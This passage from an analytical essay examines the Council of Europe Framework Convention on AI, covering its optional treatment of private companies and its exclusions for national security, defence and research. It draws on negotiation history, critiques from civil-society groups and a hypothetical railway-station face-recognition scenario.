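The Assembly proposed several amendments to the treaty, but none to this clause. Its rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (2024), explained why in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. She had wanted equal coverage but could have accepted a proposal that circulated shortly before the final plenary. It would have covered companies by default and let states exclude them on strict conditions, but those states would still have had to take appropriate steps to address the risks. The drafting group replaced this with a system she described as "à la carte", too late for a meaningful discussion in plenary. She thought it unrealistic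 to reopen the negotiations, and regarded the duty to report on private actors as compensation for the weaker scope.

The Assembly argued less convincingly that the clause contradicts states' existing duty to protect people from abuses by private actors. The clause forbids parties to limit their international human-rights obligations when they carry it out. Ukraine's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights are the same as before it signed, but a Ukrainian job applicant misses the additional protection that the chapters might have brought. Stoyanova even argues that the Convention obliges states to regulate private actors, including through measures that prevent harm in advance. Her reading is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the official commentary's acceptance of voluntary measures unless those measures work.

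Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce the Convention's duties, whichever option a party chose. In a statement that Ævarsdóttir reproduces, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer in the talks, warned at the end of the final plenary that treating the private sector separately, including through non-binding regulation, would create "an important protection gap". It also objected to phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", and to frequent references to domestic law, which it thought undermined the purpose of a common international standard. The EU's data protection supervisor expected such general and "largely declarative" provisions to lead countries to apply the treaty differently.

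Ævarsdóttir shared much of this concern but found the references to domestic law less worrying than they looked, because under the official commentary they should matter only where domestic law protects people better than international law does.

These doubts weaken the case both for and against the clause. If the chapters are too vague to enforce, applying them to companies won't achieve much. For the rejected job applicant, the option the government chose probably matters less than whether the country has specific and enforceable rules on automated hiring. The Assembly was asking member states for a fairly modest improvement, but it was right that full application is the better choice, since it gives the public and other governments a list of points to press.

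### Whether "opt-out" is the right word

The final text differs from the opt-out model that negotiators discussed, so calling the clause an opt-out is misleading. The text doesn't apply the chapters to companies by default, and it doesn't let any party exempt companies altogether. A government also can't use a reservation to avoid the duty to address risks, because the only reservation the Convention permits lets federal states adjust their obligations to the division of powers between central and regional governments.

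The clause is better described as a binding duty that gives parties wide freedom in how they meet it. In practice, a party could still come close to opting out by publishing a voluntary code and doing little to promote it.

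## The exclusions for national security, defence and research

The rest of Article 3 sets out three exclusions, which apply to both public bodies and companies. A party may exclude AI activities that protect its national security. National defence is always excluded. Research on an AI system is excluded until the system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

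### What each exclusion covers

Under Article 3(2), the national-security exclusion, a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. A government can still apply the treaty to its intelligence services, and it doesn't have to declare whether it does, although it must declare its choice for companies. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report adds that the exclusion covers activities by any type of organisation, so it applies to a contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service.

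The national security exclusion comes with an "understanding" that the excluded activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. According to the Explanatory Report, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. Where the party's other treaties require it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

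The same commentary limits the exclusion. The Convention covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. If a system has both national security uses and other uses, the Convention applies to the other uses.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty. It sets no conditions and gives the parties no choice. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. The Explanatory Report notes only that international law still applies to military AI.

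Babická and Giacomin, lawyers from the International Commission of Jurists, find this unconvincing in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), because the same statute gives the organisation authority over human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies to military matters, since it has an article on suspending some rights in wartime. The statute probably didn't compel the drafters to exclude defence so completely. Babická and Giacomin also worry about military technology that is later put to civilian use, but the Framework Convention would presumably apply to those uses once they had nothing to do with defence.

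The research exclusion in Article 3(3) is the narrowest. It ends when a system becomes available for use, though the Convention doesn't specify whether a system that a developer uses only in-house counts as available. Before then, parties must still promote safe innovation and exchange information about risks that arise in research.

Campaign groups wanted duties to apply from the start of development, and some asked for compulsory impact assessments at the design stage of high-risk or public-sector systems. Officials feared this would stifle innovation and argued that harm arises when people use AI. Hoxtell describes this disagreement as minor compared with those over companies and national security.

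Babická and Giacomin object that without an early check, developers can build systems that violate human rights by default. The Explanatory Report partly addresses this by stating that once a system is available, it must in principle comply with the Convention, including in how its makers designed and developed it. A developer who ignored biased training data could therefore face questions later, when the problem would be more expensive to fix.

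### One camera network, several users

Suppose a city installs cameras at its main railway station, with software that compares passengers' faces with a list of wanted people. The police use it to find luggage thieves. This is ordinary law enforcement, so the Convention applies in full. Someone has to assess the risk that the software will mistake innocent passengers for suspects, keep records and monitor errors. A passenger detained because of a false match must have a way to complain.

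Suppose an intelligence service uses the same cameras as the police to follow a suspected foreign spy. The government doesn't have to apply the AI treaty to this surveillance, but the police keep all their duties under the treaty even though they share the system. In a Council of Europe country, the service also remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. It needs a legal basis for following the suspect, and the surveillance has to be necessary and proportionate.

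A police search for someone who may be planning a bomb attack is harder to classify. The Convention covers police work against threats to public security, but only where national security isn't at stake, and many governments would say that terrorism threatens both. The Convention contains no test for deciding whether the exclusion applies, so the government would decide first, and quite possibly no one else would review its decision.

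If soldiers used the cameras to guard a military train, the treaty would automatically not apply. The supplier's early trials would count as research if they took place in a closed hall with volunteers. A trial on ordinary passengers probably wouldn't, because the software would scan people who had not agreed to it, and a false match could get one of them stopped.

### Who wanted the national-security exclusion

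The first draft excluded AI used for national defence. In leaked comments that the Council of Europe compiled in September 2022, Japan quoted this clause and asked how "national defense" differed from the broader idea of national security. Japan also doubted that anyone could sharply separate a system's intended military and civilian uses during design, since AI generally has both.

The United States worked hard to keep companies out of the treaty, but Hoxtell's interviews suggest that it did not want an exemption for its intelligence agencies. American officials argued for covering national security, and the European Commission insisted on excluding it.

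According to these interviews, US officials had two reasons for wanting the treaty to include obligations on national security. Any government might one day apply to join, and such obligations would keep out countries such as China unless they accepted limits on their security services. The officials also thought that if the treaty was to set a global standard, states that respect human rights shouldn't exempt themselves from it on security grounds.

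The second reason is stronger. Any existing party can already keep China out by refusing to invite it. But a government that wants to defend mass surveillance at home can now point out that democracies exempted their own security services from their AI treaty.

The Commission's position followed from the AI Act. Its 2021 proposal for the Act excluded military systems but didn't explicitly exempt national security. EU governments insisted on excluding both, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member country. While that argument continued, the Commission didn't know what it could agree to in Strasbourg. The final Act exempted military, defence and national-security uses, and EU governments gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Convention. The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states would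 not change their position.

These legal constraints explain why the Commission couldn't agree to cover national security, but not why EU governments didn't want it to. The EU treaty limits what the EU can do, but it doesn't prevent France or Poland from accepting international obligations for their own intelligence services, as both did when they joined the European Convention on Human Rights. EU governments seem not to have wanted further obligations in this area.

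Hoxtell relies on a government participant in the talks and a civil-society representative for the American reasons, and on a Commission representative for the Commission's mandate. The account of the mandate has more support. Babická and Giacomin had already written in 2024 that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion in line with the AI Act, and a recital in an EU proposal on the Convention, reproduced by EU Monitor, cites both the AI Act's exclusion and the EU treaty. No public document confirms the American reasons, because Stoyanova found that the Council of Europe has not released states' negotiating positions.

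### How much "national security" could hide

Campaigners opposed the exclusion well before the text was final. In July 2023, a group of organisations asked the negotiators not to include blanket exemptions for defence or national security, as EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* reports. That September, civil-society groups warned that such exemptions could help authoritarian governments, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

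In an open letter in March 2024, ECNL and others argued that nothing justified "the unconditional waiving" of the safeguards that usually apply in these fields. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, thought the exemption left room for human-rights abuses. AlgorithmWatch called national security a vague term that could cover uses such as face recognition in public spaces, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles.

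The term is vague, and neither the Convention nor the Explanatory Report defines it. But most of AlgorithmWatch's examples would normally fall under the Convention. These include police use of face recognition, as at the railway station, and border control, which the Explanatory Report lists among the uses of AI whose risks parties should consider. Whether the Convention covers the use of AI to search social media depends on the purpose. A tax office looking for undeclared income would have to follow the Convention, while a counter-espionage unit would not.

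The official limits only help if governments apply them honestly, and the Convention provides little means of checking whether they do. Ævarsdóttir, the rapporteur for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, noted that parties must report on private companies but not on their use of the security exclusion. If a government reclassified its border software as a national-security system, the other parties might never find out.

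The exclusion waives only duties under the Convention, so the open letter went too far in suggesting that it also waives safeguards in international, European and national law. The European Court of Human Rights can still examine security measures, and usually asks whether a restriction is legitimate, necessary and proportionate. Babická and Giacomin add that the Court has been inconsistent, especially in terrorism cases, and has given governments more discretion at some times than at others.

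The Court is also a poor substitute for the duties that the exclusion removes. It acts only when someone brings a case, which is difficult for people who don't know that an intelligence service's software has flagged them. The Convention's duties to assess risks and monitor systems are meant to find problems before anyone has to sue.

The argument from existing law is weaker still outside Europe. The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which also signed the open letter, points out in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) that the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't bind countries such as Canada, Japan or the United States. These countries have similar obligations under the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but no international court can enforce the Covenant against them.

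Article 3(2) excludes national security activities "with the understanding that" they are consistent with applicable international law. Hoxtell reports that civil society won this wording, but how much it won depends on whether the wording is a condition. If it is, a government that used AI for unlawful surveillance would lose the exclusion and break the AI treaty as well. Ævarsdóttir thought the wording didn't change the nature of the exclusion. Her reading is probably safer, because "with the understanding that" is weaker than "provided that", which the drafters could have used.

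### The model in Convention 108+

Critics of the exclusion still left room for security needs. CINGO suggested that the treaty could leave national security unmentioned and let national courts weigh it against human rights. Alternatively, it could allow restrictions on security grounds if they were clearly set out in law and were necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

The Council of Europe had already taken the second approach in Convention 108+, the updated version of its data-protection treaty. The convention applies when security services handle personal data, and a party can make exceptions for national security only if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Ævarsdóttir cited the convention as one reason a full exemption in the AI treaty was unjustified.

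Convention 108+ requires a government to justify each departure from that treaty's own rules. The AI treaty's Explanatory Report contains almost the same test, but there the government has to justify its surveillance under other human-rights law. It can then ignore the AI treaty's rules without further explanation.

Under a clause like the one in Convention 108+, the intelligence service in the railway station example could easily justify not telling the suspected spy about the search. But it would struggle to explain why national security required it to skip testing the software for false matches, since following the wrong person would not help the service either.

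In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed deleting the defence exclusion and rewriting Article 3(2) to cover both national security and defence. The new text would have let a party "restrict the application" of the Convention to activities "necessary to protect" its security or defence interests. Ævarsdóttir had based this wording partly on an option negotiators had already seen in the December 2023 draft. She was willing to compromise on companies but wrote that she could not accept a full exemption for national security.

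The Assembly's text was stricter than "related to", but weaker than Convention 108+. It was weaker because, read literally, it required the AI activity to be necessary, but not the decision to drop a particular safeguard. Ævarsdóttir suggested that the Explanatory Report could spell out the full human-rights test. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with both exclusions unchanged. Article 3(2) is optional, so a government can still choose to require its intelligence services to test and monitor their AI systems as the Convention prescribes.
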